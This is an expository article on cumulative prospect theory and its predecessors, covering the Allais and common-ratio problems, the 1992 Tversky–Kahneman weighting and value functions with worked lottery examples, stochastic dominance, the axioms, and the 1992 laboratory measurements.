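# Cumulative prospect theory, probability weighting and their neural-network versions as models of risky choice

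## Choices between lotteries and why expected utility fails to describe them

Cumulative prospect theory is a mathematical model of how people choose between options whose payoffs depend on chance. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced it in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992) as a revision of their 1979 model. In both versions, people judge payoffs as gains or losses from a reference point, and a curve converts stated probabilities into the weights they carry in the choice. Tversky and Kahneman chose the formulas for their curves by hand. Researchers have since replaced these formulas with neural networks (flexible functions with many adjustable numbers) that learn the curves from thousands of recorded choices. All of these models are attempts to repair an older one, expected utility, and they keep much of its structure.

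### Lotteries, expected value and expected utility

A lottery, also called a gamble or a prospect, is a list of possible payoffs with their probabilities. An 80% chance of 4,000 and a 20% chance of nothing is a lottery, and so is 3,000 for sure. A choice problem is a pair of lotteries from which a person picks one.

The expected value of a lottery is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. For the 80% chance of 4,000 it is 0.80 × 4,000 = 3,200, which is 200 more than the sure 3,000. Many people take the sure amount all the same. Expected utility makes room for them by first passing each payoff x through a utility function u, a curve that turns money into subjective value:

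EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose that u is the square root. The sure 3,000 then has a utility of 54.8, while the lottery has an expected utility of 0.80 × 63.2 = 50.6, so a person with this utility function takes the sure amount. The lottery's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that this person would find exactly as good as the lottery, is 2,560. A utility function that flattens as payoffs grow, like the square root, produces risk aversion, which means that the person prefers a sure amount to any lottery with the same expected value.

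A person's utilities can be worked out from their choices between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives an example with three holidays, of which Amsterdam is the worst and Cardiff the best. If you are indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75, and if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4.

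In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern justified ranking lotteries by this sum. They proved that a person's preferences fit expected utility, for some utility function, exactly when they satisfy four axioms. The person can compare any two lotteries. If they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. No outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, rules a lottery out. The preferences also obey independence.

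Most criticism of expected utility has targeted the independence axiom. Under this axiom, a person who prefers lottery A to lottery B must also prefer a given chance of playing A to the same chance of playing B, when the remaining probability leads to the same outcome in both cases. Suppose someone prefers 10 for sure to a 50% chance of 25. If a coin is tossed first, and tails means they get nothing whichever option they picked, the choice becomes one between a 50% chance of 10 and a 25% chance of 25. Independence requires them to still choose the 10. This is hard to fault in the abstract, because the outcome on tails is the same for both options and so gives no reason to switch.

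Stochastic dominance is a weaker principle than independence. One lottery dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every payoff level, and a higher chance for some level. For example, a lottery that pays 100 or 20 with equal chances dominates one that pays 100 or 10 with equal chances. Both give a 50% chance of 100, but the first gives a 100% chance of at least 20, while the second gives only 50%. Expected utility never ranks a dominated lottery higher so long as more money is better than less, and the principle follows from independence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017). A theory can drop independence and still respect dominance, and most theorists who have given up independence have wanted to keep dominance.

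### The choice problems of 1979

In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) gave choice problems to students and university faculty in Israel. The payoffs were hypothetical and in Israeli pounds, when the median family's net income was about 3,000 pounds a month. Respondents answered anonymously. Each booklet had at most a dozen problems, and the researchers varied the order of the problems and the side of the page on which each lottery appeared. Groups in Stockholm and Michigan gave essentially the same pattern of answers to some of the problems.

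| Riskier lottery | Share choosing it | Safer lottery | Share choosing it | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4,000 | 20% | win 3,000 for sure | 80% | 95 |
| 20% chance of winning 4,000 | 65% | 25% chance of winning 3,000 | 35% | 95 |
| 80% chance of losing 4,000 | 92% | lose 3,000 for sure | 8% | 95 |
| 20% chance of losing 4,000 | 42% | 25% chance of losing 3,000 | 58% | 95 |
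| 0.1% chance of winning 5,000 | 72% | win 5 for sure | 28% | 72 |
| 0.1% chance of losing 5,000 | 17% | lose 5 for sure | 83% | 72 |

The top two rows hold the same pair of payoffs, with both probabilities divided by four in the lower one. Most people took the safer lottery before the division and the riskier one after it. No utility function allows this. Since the zero of the scale is free, set u(0) = 0. Choosing the sure 3,000 then means

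u(3,000) > 0.80 u(4,000), so u(3,000)/u(4,000) > 0.80,

while choosing the 20% chance of 4,000 means

0.20 u(4,000) > 0.25 u(3,000), so u(3,000)/u(4,000) < 0.80.

The ratio cannot be both above and below 0.80, whatever the shape of u, so a more elaborate curve does not help. The choices violate independence, which requires a preference between two options to stay the same when each is offered with only a 25% chance. A 25% chance of the sure 3,000 is a 25% chance of 3,000, and a 25% chance of playing the other lottery is a 20% chance of 4,000. Economists call this pattern the common-ratio effect. Kahneman and Tversky report that more than half of their respondents individually made choices that violate expected utility theory.

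The French economist Maurice Allais had proposed examples of this kind in 1953, and the best-known can be described with 100 numbered tickets. In the first problem, one option pays 2,400 on every ticket. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, 2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and 2,400 on the rest. Kahneman and Tversky found that 82% of 72 respondents chose the sure 2,400. The second problem changes the payoff on tickets 35 to 100 to nothing in both options. In each problem, the two options pay the same on those tickets, yet in the second 83% chose the option with the 2,500. Of the respondents, 61% made both majority choices.

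Individually, the problems about losses and tiny probabilities contradict the risk aversion that economists usually added to expected utility, but not expected utility itself, because a utility curve that bends upward over the right range of money would fit each of them. Of 95 respondents, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000, although the gamble loses 3,200 on average. In another problem, 72% preferred a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 5,000 to a sure gain of 5, which is the lottery's expected value.

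The answers about losses also rule out the explanation that people chose as they did between gains because they like a high expected value and dislike variability. The sure loss of 3,000 has the higher expected value and no variability, but very few people chose it, because its certainty made it less attractive.

### What Kahneman and Tversky drew from the answers

Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people value changes in wealth relative to a reference point, rather than final wealth. Their clearest evidence is a pair of problems. One group imagined that they had received 1,000 and then chose between 500 more for sure and an even chance of 1,000 more; 84% took the sure 500. Another group imagined that they had received 2,000 and then chose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000; 69% took the gamble. The two problems are identical in final wealth, since both offer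 1,500 for sure or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. The respondents seem to have ignored the bonus and reacted to the words "win" and "lose".

The utility function, which Kahneman and Tversky call the value function, therefore starts at zero at the reference point. It flattens with distance in both directions, which makes people cautious with gains and willing to gamble over losses. It is also steeper for losses than for gains, a property later writers call loss aversion. The evidence is that most people dislike an even bet to win or lose the same amount x. Both outcomes have the same probability and so get the same weight, which means the bet is unattractive only if losing x hurts more than winning x pleases.

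Finally, a decision weight replaces each probability. In the 1979 version, a lottery that pays x with probability p, y with probability q and otherwise nothing has the value

V = π(p)u(x) + π(q)u(y),

where π is a curve with π(0) = 0 and π(1) = 1. (A slightly different formula covers lotteries that are certain to win something or certain to lose something.) The weight is not a belief. Someone who knows perfectly well that a coin is fair may still give its 50% chance a weight below one half when choosing.

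Weights of this sort resolve the contradiction over the 3,000 and the 4,000. The majority choices now require only that u(3,000)/u(4,000) lie above π(0.80) and below π(0.20)/π(0.25). If u is still the square root, the ratio is 0.87. With illustrative weights of π(0.80) = 0.61, π(0.25) = 0.29 and π(0.20) = 0.26, the sure 3,000 beats the 80% chance of 4,000 by 54.8 to 38.6. When both probabilities are divided by four, the 4,000 wins by 16.4 to 15.9. This happens because the weight falls by 39% between certainty and 80%, but by only about 10% between 25% and 20%. Preferring the one-in-a-thousand chance likewise implies a weight above 0.001 if the utility function flattens for gains. Together, the utility and weighting functions make attitudes to risk depend on the sign of the payoff and the size of the probability, a fourfold pattern that laboratory studies later measured.

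If the weighting function π transforms each probability separately, a person can value a dominated lottery more highly than the one that dominates it. Kahneman and Tversky therefore had to assume that people spot and discard dominated lotteries beforehand. The cumulative formula of 1992 removes this problem.

### Noise, and how to score a model

The 1979 findings have broadly held up. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* tested the original problems on 4,098 people in 19 countries and reproduced the results for 94% of the problems, though with weaker effects. The common-ratio effect varies more across experiments. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) reanalysed 143 experimental designs and found the usual effect in 59.4%, no effect in 30.1% and the reverse in 10.5%. The effect appears more often when the probabilities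 shrink by a large factor, when the middle payoff is close to the highest, and when the stakes are large and hypothetical. The 1979 problem had large hypothetical stakes and a middle payoff three quarters of the highest, both of which favour the effect.

There is also the matter of inconsistency. People who meet the same choice problem twice often answer differently, so a model needs a step from the values of two lotteries to the probability of choosing one. The usual step is the logit choice rule:

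P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ[V(A) − V(B)]))

V is the value the model assigns to a lottery, and θ is a sensitivity parameter. At θ = 0 the person picks each lottery half the time, and as θ grows they pick the higher-valued one almost every time. The higher-valued lottery gets 73% of the choices when θ times the difference in value is 1, and 95% when it is 3. Economists and psychologists know the formula from Duncan Luce's work of 1959 and Daniel McFadden's of 1974, and physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution (*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, 2026). The rule works with any theory's V, so researchers can use it to compare theories on equal terms. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026), for example, uses the same logistic function to turn both expected value and cumulative prospect theory into predicted choices, with a precision parameter for each person.

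The logit rule complicates the simple reading of the 1979 data. Dividing both probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so mistakes become more common. Suppose that everyone has the same utility function and that 80% choose the sure 3,000. Expected utility with the logit rule then predicts that 59% will choose the 3,000 after the division, whatever the utility function is. If the two answers are independent, about 33% of people will switch from safe to risky and only 12% from risky to safe, which looks like a common-ratio effect although nobody's preferences have changed. This noise can push the share choosing the 3,000 towards one half, but not down to the 35% that Kahneman and Tversky observed, even if people have different tastes. The division moves each person's probability of choosing the safer lottery towards one half without crossing it, so that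 probability cannot fall by more than half, and an average of 80% cannot drop below 40%.

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, pressed this objection by having 900 participants value lotteries instead of choosing between them. They found no systematic common-ratio preference. But valuations have their own problems, since people sometimes choose one lottery and bid more for the other, as Kahneman and Tversky already knew. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, had 115 students in Zurich choose between 18 pairs of lotteries eleven times each, and recorded how long every answer took. If, at every point in time, a student has picked A by then in more of the repetitions than B, any model in a very wide class that fits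 the data must rank A above B, whatever form the noise takes. The test identified a preference in almost 90% of cases, and violations of expected utility were frequent among them. This is good evidence that the effect is real for many people, but it does not show how much of the older data was noise.

Researchers mostly compare whole models by how well they predict choices in problems that were not used to fit them, because a flexible model can otherwise score well by fitting chance variation in the data. For each problem, a model predicts the share of people who will pick one of the lotteries. The prediction error (MSE) is the squared difference between the predicted and observed shares, averaged over the held-back problems. A prediction of 70% where 60% chose the lottery contributes a squared error of 0.01. In the contest that Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) describe in *Predicting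 human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, entrants had data on 210 problems, and the organisers published 60 more only after the deadline. Even a perfect model has some error, because observed shares vary by chance. With 25 people and a true share of one half, this variation alone contributes 0.01 on average. Plonsky and colleagues therefore also express the error as the number of people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model does. On 48 of the held-back problems, an error of 0.0100 corresponded to about fifteen people and an error of 0.0198 to about seven.

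## How cumulative prospect theory values a lottery

Separable weighting, used in the main 1979 formula, makes a payoff's weight depend only on its own probability. This can greatly overvalue a lottery with many payoffs. Take a lottery with a one-in-ten chance of each of $91, $92 and so on up to $100. A sure $100 dominates it, since the lottery never pays more than that. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate of the weighting curve for gains gives a 10% chance a weight of about 0.186, so the ten weights add up to about 1.86. With the utility function from the same study, the lottery is worth as much as a sure $194.

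The 1979 theory avoided this case by covering only lotteries with at most two non-zero payoffs, but the same problem occurs there on a smaller scale. A 20% chance of $100 dominates a lottery that gives a 10% chance of $100 and a 10% chance of $99. Yet the same curves value the first at 15.0 and the second at 21.3, because each 10% chance gets a weight of 0.19, and together these exceed the weight of 0.26 for a 20% chance. Kahneman and Tversky had assumed that people merge identical payoffs before choosing, which solves the problem for two separate 10% chances of $100. For $100 and $99, the theory has to rely on their assumption that people discard dominated lotteries.

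Discarding dominated lotteries can make a person's choices cyclical. On these numbers, the 20% chance of $100 is worth a sure $22, and the lottery with the $99 in it is worth a sure $32. The person would therefore choose a sure $27 over the 20% chance of $100, and the lottery with the $99 over the sure $27. But they would choose the 20% chance of $100 over the lottery with the $99, because they would notice that the 20% chance is the dominant option.

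### Weighting the chance of doing at least this well

The economist John Quiggin proposed a way out in 1982, and David Schmeidler published a version for events without stated probabilities in 1989. Their idea was to apply the weighting function to the chance of getting at least a given payoff, instead of the chance of getting exactly that payoff. The decision weight of a payoff is then a difference:

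weight of x = w(chance of x or more) − w(chance of more than x)

In the lottery with ten payoffs, $100 is the highest payoff and has a 10% chance, so its weight is w(0.10) = 0.186. The chance of $99 or more is 20%, so the weight of $99 is w(0.20) − w(0.10) = 0.261 − 0.186 ≈ 0.074. Further down the list, the weights shrink to about 0.05 for the middle payoffs, then rise to 0.104 for $92 and 0.288 for $91. They add up to exactly one because the intermediate terms cancel, leaving w(1) = 1. The lottery is now worth a little under $95, which is sensible given its average payoff of $95.50.

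All ten payoffs have the same probability, but the weight of the worst is almost six times the weight of a middling one, which is an effect of rank dependence. Fehr-Duda and Epper (2012), in *Probability and Risk*, explain rank dependence by the salience of extreme payoffs and add that readers often misunderstand it. Even when the weighting function lies above the diagonal for small probabilities, an unlikely payoff in the middle of the ranking can have a weight much smaller than its probability. Haim Levy and Moshe Levy had taken equal probabilities to imply equal weights when they tested the theory. Wakker (2003), in *Data of Levy and Levy (2002) Actually Support Prospect Theory*, replied that the weights of equally likely payoffs were 0.29 against 0.13 or 0.16. A lottery with two gains and two losses, each with a 25% chance, has these weights: 0.29 for the largest gain and the largest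 loss, 0.13 for the smaller gain and 0.16 for the smaller loss.

Part of this was already in the 1979 theory. For a lottery that is certain to win something, say x with probability p and otherwise a smaller gain y, Kahneman and Tversky treated y as money in the bank and weighted only the extra:

V = u(y) + π(p)[u(x) − u(y)]

Multiplying this out gives x a weight of π(p) and y a weight of 1 − π(p), which are the rank-dependent weights. If gains and losses share one weighting function, original and cumulative prospect theory agree on every lottery with two payoffs, and on lotteries with three payoffs that include both a gain and a loss. They differ on lotteries such as one that offers two different gains and a chance of nothing.

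### The formula of 1992

Tversky and Kahneman applied the cumulative method twice, once to the gains and once to the losses. Their valuation has four steps.

1. Split the lottery into a gain part, in which 0 replaces every loss, and a loss part, in which 0 replaces every gain.
2. Rank the gains from the best down and the losses from the worst up.
3. Work out the decision weights. For a gain x, the weight is w+(chance of x or more) − w+(chance of more than x). For a loss x, it is w−(chance of x or worse) − w−(chance of worse than x).
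4. Multiply each payoff's utility by its weight and add everything up.

The order is reversed for losses because the worst loss, like the best gain, is the payoff furthest from the reference point on its side. Fehr-Duda and Epper accordingly call w+ a good-news weighting function and w− a bad-news one. A payoff of zero needs no weight, since u(0) = 0.

To get numbers one needs particular curves. The 1992 paper used

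u(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and u(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses,

w+(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61,

and the same formula for w− with 0.69 in place of 0.61. The four numbers are medians of estimates that Tversky and Kahneman made separately for 25 graduate students. The 2.25 is λ, the strength of loss aversion. The theory itself requires only that u, w+ and w− increase, that u(0) = 0, and that both weighting functions run from 0 at impossibility to 1 at certainty. The formulas give these weights:

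| Probability | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w+ | 0.055 | 0.186 | 0.291 | 0.421 | 0.568 | 0.712 | 0.912 |
| w− | 0.040 | 0.170 | 0.294 | 0.454 | 0.626 | 0.775 | 0.945 |

### Some lotteries worked through

Suppose a lottery pays $100 with a 10% chance, $50 with a 40% chance and otherwise nothing. There are only gains. The $100 has a weight of w+(0.10) = 0.186. The chance of $50 or more is 50%, so the $50 has a weight of w+(0.50) − w+(0.10) = 0.421 − 0.186 = 0.234. The utilities are 100^0.88 = 57.5 and 50^0.88 = 31.3, and so

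V = 0.186 × 57.5 + 0.234 × 31.3 = 18.0.

The sure amount with a utility of 18.0 is 18.0^(1/0.88), or about $26.80. This certainty equivalent is below the expected value of $30, so a person with these curves is mildly risk averse here. Separable weighting would give the $50 a weight of w+(0.40) = 0.370 and the whole lottery a certainty equivalent of $34, which would imply that the same person is risk seeking. The difference comes entirely from the rank of the $50. Cumulative weighting stacks its 40% chance on top of the 10% chance of something better, which places it in the flat middle of the curve. Separable weighting measures the 40% chance from zero, so it includes the steep stretch there.

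Now take an even chance of winning $100 or losing $50. The gain has a weight of w+(0.50) = 0.421 and the loss a weight of w−(0.50) = 0.454. The utility of the loss is −2.25 × 31.3 = −70.4. Then

V = 0.421 × 57.5 − 0.454 × 70.4 = 24.2 − 31.9 = −7.7.

The value is negative although the lottery pays $25 on average. A person with these curves would turn it down, and would even accept a sure loss of up to about $4 to avoid it. The value is negative mainly because of λ. With λ = 1 and everything else the same, it would be +10.

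This person would accept the risk of losing $50 only if the possible gain were at least about $137. The median participant in the 1992 experiment wanted only $101, so a single set of median parameters does not closely reproduce even the answers of the people it describes.

Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the theory with a die game. You receive the number rolled in dollars if it is even and pay it if it is odd, so each payoff has a probability of one sixth. Counting down from the best gain, the weights are w+(1/6) = 0.239 for $6, w+(1/3) − w+(1/6) = 0.097 for $4 and w+(1/2) − w+(1/3) = 0.085 for $2. Counting up from the worst loss, they are 0.231 for −$5, 0.119 for −$3 and 0.105 for −$1. You win 50 cents on average, but the game's value with the median curves is −1.4, which is as bad as a sure loss of about 60 cents.

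The same arithmetic handles Allais's problem with the 100 tickets. Setting the utility of 2,400 to 1, the utility of 2,500 is 1.037. The sure 2,400 is worth 1, and the option with the 2,500 is worth

w+(0.33) × 1.037 + [w+(0.99) − w+(0.33)] × 1 = 0.346 + 0.577 = 0.924.

In the second problem, a 34% chance of 2,400 is worth w+(0.34) = 0.339 and a 33% chance of 2,500 is worth 0.346, so the formula predicts both majority choices. The one ticket that pays nothing lowers the weight on winning by 1 − w+(0.99) = 0.088 when winning would otherwise be certain, but by only w+(0.34) − w+(0.33) = 0.005 when the chance of winning is about a third.

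The effect also occurs when no probabilities are stated. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers a problem of the same form, with payoffs that depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. In the first version, 68% chose a sure $25,000 over an option that could pay $75,000, $25,000 or nothing. The second version removed the $25,000 that both options paid if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points, and 77% chose the riskier option. The theory covers such cases by attaching weights directly to events. W+ is then a function that assigns numbers to events, and the weight of a payoff is again the value of W+ for "at least this good" minus its value for "better than this".

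### What two weighting functions allow

In a lottery with only gains, or only losses, the decision weights add up to one. In a mixed lottery they need not, because gains and losses have separate weighting curves. The two weights in the even bet add up to 0.875. Since u(0) = 0, this has the same effect as putting the missing 0.125 on a payoff of zero. With the 1992 curves, the total is below one for nearly all bets with one gain and one loss. It exceeds one only when the chance of winning is about 1% or less.

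Because gains and losses have separate curves, a person's risk aversion for gains does not determine how risk seeking they are for losses. A person with the median parameters finds a sure gain of $100 as attractive as a 71% chance of winning $200, and a sure loss of $100 as bad as a 64% chance of losing $200. Both figures would be 50% if u and w had no curvature. This person is therefore risk averse for the gain and risk seeking for the loss, and the risk aversion is stronger.

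One of the two older theories that are special cases of cumulative prospect theory uses the same probability weighting function for gains and losses (w− = w+). Kahneman and Tversky made this assumption in 1979, and the economists Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden made it in a cumulative model ten years later. Tversky and Wakker (1995) call this property reflection in *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights*. If the utility curve also has the same exponent for gains and losses, a lottery over gains with a certainty equivalent of $37 has a certainty equivalent of −$37 when every gain is replaced by an equal loss.

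The other special case, w−(p) = 1 − w+(1 − p), gives Quiggin's rank-dependent utility. Counting up from the worst loss with this w− produces the same weights as continuing to count down from the best gain with w+, so a single weighting function covers the whole ranking, with no break at the reference point. The weights always add up to one. But a person who gives the better half of an even bet a weight of 0.421 must give the worse half 0.579, even if both halves are losses.

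| Version | Weight of a 50% chance of a loss | Total weight in an even win-or-lose bet | Certainty equivalent of a 50% chance of losing $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate curves (1992 medians) | 0.454 | 0.875 | −$41 |
| w− = w+ | 0.421 | 0.841 | −$37 |
| w−(p) = 1 − w+(1 − p) | 0.579 | 1 | −$54 |

The median participant in 1992 treated a 50% chance of losing $100 as equal to a sure loss of $42. The first row comes close partly because Tversky and Kahneman fitted its curves to these data. The last row gets even the direction wrong, predicting risk aversion for an even chance of a loss, where these participants were mostly risk seeking. Tversky and Kahneman also checked the 25 participants individually and found that all of them had both w+(0.5) and w−(0.5) below one half, which reflection permits. Rank-dependent utility requires one of the two to be above one half whenever the other is below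 it, and nobody fitted that pattern. For choices with stated probabilities, a single curve for gains and losses approximates two separate curves fairly well.

### Why the formula never prefers a dominated lottery

The proof takes a few lines once the value has a different form. Each payoff's utility is a stack of steps. The $50 in the first worked example is the step from nothing to $50, and the $100 is that step plus another from $50 to $100. Collecting the terms by step instead of by payoff gives

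V = w+(0.50) × [u(50) − u(0)] + w+(0.10) × [u(100) − u(50)],

which is 13.2 + 4.9 = 18.0, as before. The weight of each step is w+ of the chance of getting at least that far up. Fehr-Duda and Epper write the theory in this way for two gains and two losses, and it works for any number.

Let lottery A dominate lottery B. List every payoff level that appears in either.

- For the gains, the value is the sum over levels of w+(chance of reaching the level) × (utility of the step up to it). A's chance of reaching each level is at least as high as B's. The function w+ increases and every step is positive, so A's gain part is worth at least as much as B's.
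- For the losses, the value is minus the sum over levels of w−(chance of falling to the level or below) × (size of the step down to it). A's chance of falling that far is never higher than B's, so A's loss part subtracts no more than B's.
- Dominance requires a strict difference at some level. That level makes one of these comparisons strict, and so V(A) > V(B).

The argument holds for any increasing curves. It fails for separable weighting because the weight of a step is then a sum of separately transformed probabilities, and splitting one probability into two can raise that sum.

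People sometimes choose dominated lotteries, and in some problems most of them do. In 1986, Tversky and Kahneman described a problem about marbles in which the wording hid the dominance, and 58% of 124 people chose the worse lottery. When they published cumulative prospect theory in 1992, they conceded that, unlike the original version, it could not explain such choices.

Michael Birnbaum, a psychologist and persistent critic of the theory, found a method of constructing lotteries that reliably produces these choices. Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, start with a 10% chance of $12 and a 90% chance of $96. They make a better lottery by raising the payoff to $14 for half of the 10% chance, and a worse one by instead lowering the payoff to $90 for a small part of the 90% chance. The better lottery then has two poor payoffs and one good one, while the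 worse lottery has one poor payoff and two good ones. Birnbaum and Navarrete prove that people must choose the better lottery if their preferences are transitive, raising a payoff improves a lottery, and merging identical payoffs changes nothing. Cumulative prospect theory has all three properties, so it predicts that people will choose the better lottery.

Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025), in *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, ran the same choice online, using pounds and lottery tickets, and analysed data from 1,072 people. The dominated lottery had 17 tickets for £96, one for £90 and two for £12. The other had 18 tickets for £96, one for £14 and one for £12. Of those who saw this choice, 68% picked the dominated lottery, and 71% did so in a similar problem. Another group saw the first choice with the tickets listed on four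 matching lines, so that the two lotteries could be compared line by line, and only 18% of them picked the dominated lottery. The researchers also made people switch between the two displays at least six times before choosing again, and the share of dominated choices fell by just 11 percentage points.

Adding noise to the theory does not explain these choices. With the 1992 curves, the two lotteries are worth £70.30 and £69.70, which is close enough to predict many mistakes. But a logit choice rule cannot predict that people choose the worse lottery more than half the time. The theory also cannot distinguish the two displays, since they show the same probabilities of the same payoffs. Separable weighting gives absurd results with ten payoffs, but it does better here. It values the dominated lottery at 44.9 and the dominating one at 42.0. When the tickets are on four lines and people do not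 merge them, the values become 45.5 and 46.1, so the order reverses. Birnbaum's models also let the weight of a payoff depend on how the lottery is split up, but they use different formulas.

### The axioms behind the theory

Like expected utility, cumulative prospect theory's valuation rule can be derived from axioms, so researchers can test the theory without first assuming particular shapes for its value and weighting functions.

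Wakker and Tversky (1993), in *An Axiomatization of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, start by asking when choices reveal that one difference in utility is larger than another. Let (11, 20) be a bet on a biased coin that pays 11 on heads and 20 on tails. Suppose that someone likes (11, 20) at least as much as (10, 21), but prefers (30, 21) to (31, 20). One more unit on heads made up for one unit less on tails when it raised 10 to 11, but not when it raised 30 to 31. Under expected utility, the step from 10 to 11 must therefore add more utility than the step from 30 to 31. Suppose that the same person also prefers (40, 31) to (41, 30), and (41, 10) to (40, 11). By the same reasoning about tails, the step from 30 to 31 must add more utility than the step from 10 to 11, so expected utility can't explain all four preferences with any utility function.

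In rank-dependent theories the first inference is invalid. Tails pays more than heads in the first pair of bets and less than heads in the second. A person who gives extra weight to the worse result therefore gives tails more weight in the second pair, and this alone can explain the switch. In the third and fourth comparisons tails is always the worse result, so the inference from them is valid. A weight of one third for the better result and two thirds for the worse, with a utility function that gets steeper above 20, reproduces all four answers (the first as a tie).

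Wakker and Tversky give a second example, which rank alone cannot explain. Each bet lists the result for heads first, then tails. Someone likes (−2, −9) at least as much as (−4, −6), but (2, −6) at least as much as (4, −9). The same person likes (10, 4) at least as much as (12, 2), but prefers (12, −4) to (10, −2). The first two preferences imply that moving from −4 to −2 is worth more than moving from 2 to 4, and the last two imply the opposite. The heads result is higher than the tails result in all eight bets, so their ranks never change. However, the results switch between gains and losses, and a person with separate weights for gains and losses can have all four preferences.

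The central axiom is that such comparisons never contradict each other, and the theories differ only in which comparisons it covers. Expected utility requires consistency across all of them. Rank-dependent utility requires it only where every outcome keeps its rank. A version of expected utility with separate probabilities for gains and losses requires it only where every outcome keeps its sign. Cumulative prospect theory requires it only where both rank and sign stay the same, so it is the most permissive of the four. Each restriction on which comparisons count makes it easier to fit people's choices but harder to refute the theory with them.

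Comparability and transitivity carry over from expected utility. One of the two remaining axioms is that tiny changes in payoffs do not make preferences jump. The other is that if a bet is exactly as good as nothing, any bet with an equally attractive gain part and an equally unattractive loss part is also as good as nothing. Wakker and Tversky show that the last axiom follows from the others when there are at least three possible results and better payoffs always make a better bet.

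Luce and Fishburn (1991), in *Rank- and Sign-Dependent Linear Utility Models for Finite First-Order Gambles*, started from the idea of receiving two things at once and reached essentially the same formula before Tversky and Kahneman published theirs. Under one of their axioms, a bet whose payoffs are all gains or all losses is as good as receiving the payoff nearest to zero together with a bet on what remains after subtracting it. The only axiom they call nonrational is that people treat a bet with gains and losses as two bets held together, one with the gains and one with the losses, and they thought this assumption especially needed testing. Tversky and Kahneman objected instead to the assumption that the utility of an acceptable thing and an unacceptable thing together is the sum of their utilities. Receiving $20 and handing back $10 is the same as receiving $10, and if that holds for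 all amounts, the assumption implies that utility is proportional to money and doesn't flatten as amounts grow.

All of these axioms applied to bets on events without stated probabilities. Chateauneuf and Wakker (1999), in *An Axiomatization of Cumulative Prospect Theory for Decision under Risk*, gave the first axioms for lotteries with stated probabilities, which nearly every laboratory study uses.

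An axiomatisation of separable weighting came much later. Mononen (2025), in *An Axiomatization of Prospect Theory*, characterises it with a stronger form of the consistency axiom, in which a comparison of utility differences must hold whatever the ranks of the payoffs. Another axiom is weaker, requiring better payoffs to make a better lottery only when the list of probabilities stays the same. In the lottery with a 10% chance of $99 and a 10% chance of $100, changing $99 to $100 merges the two into one 20% chance. This requirement does not cover that change, so separable weighting can count it as a loss.

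## Laboratory measurements of the curves for gains and losses

Researchers usually measure the curves from certainty equivalents. If a person finds a 50% chance of $100 as good as a sure $36, then w+(0.5) × u(100) must equal u(36), and with enough such equations researchers can work out both functions. But the result depends on how people give their answers and on the formulas that researchers fit to them.

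### The experiment behind the 1992 numbers

Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford who had no special training in decision theory. Each student attended three one-hour sessions, several days apart, and received $25 regardless of their answers. On a typical trial, a computer showed a lottery, its expected value and seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the lottery and each amount. The student then did the same with seven new amounts in a narrower range around the point where they had switched. The certainty equivalent was the midpoint between the lowest amount the student accepted and the highest they rejected, so students never had to state it themselves. If a student accepted a smaller amount than one they had just rejected, the computer showed the problem again.

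The students valued 28 lotteries over gains and 28 over losses, each with two possible payoffs. These are the median answers for a chance of winning or losing $100 and otherwise nothing, next to the values that the 1992 formulas give:

| Chance of the $100 | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the gain | $5 | $25 | $50 | $75 | $95 |
| Median answer, gain | $14 | $25 | $36 | $52 | $78 |
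| Formula, gain | $10 | $25 | $37 | $53 | $77 |
| Median answer, loss | −$8 | −$23.50 | −$42 | −$63 | −$84 |
| Formula, loss | −$8 | −$25 | −$41 | −$59 | −$83 |

The corners of the table show what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern, in which people are risk seeking for unlikely gains and likely losses, and risk averse for likely gains and unlikely losses. The median student valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at almost three times its expected value, but a 95% chance at $17 less than its expected value. For losses, the median student considered a 5% chance of losing $100 as bad as a sure loss of $8, which is the attitude of someone who buys insurance, but a 95% chance only as bad as a sure loss of $84.

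The fourfold pattern also held within individuals. When the probability was 10% or less, 78% of choices over gains and 20% of choices over losses were risk seeking. When it was 50% or more, these shares were 10% and 87%. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four attitudes, and the other three were mostly risk seeking when losses were unlikely. Differences between people were much less systematic. Students who were unusually cautious about likely gains were not reliably cautious in the other cases. Tversky and Kahneman think earlier researchers underrated the fourfold pattern because they had looked for correlations of this kind between people's attitudes. The answers were also noisy. Across students, certainty equivalents for the same lottery in two sessions had an average correlation of only 0.55.

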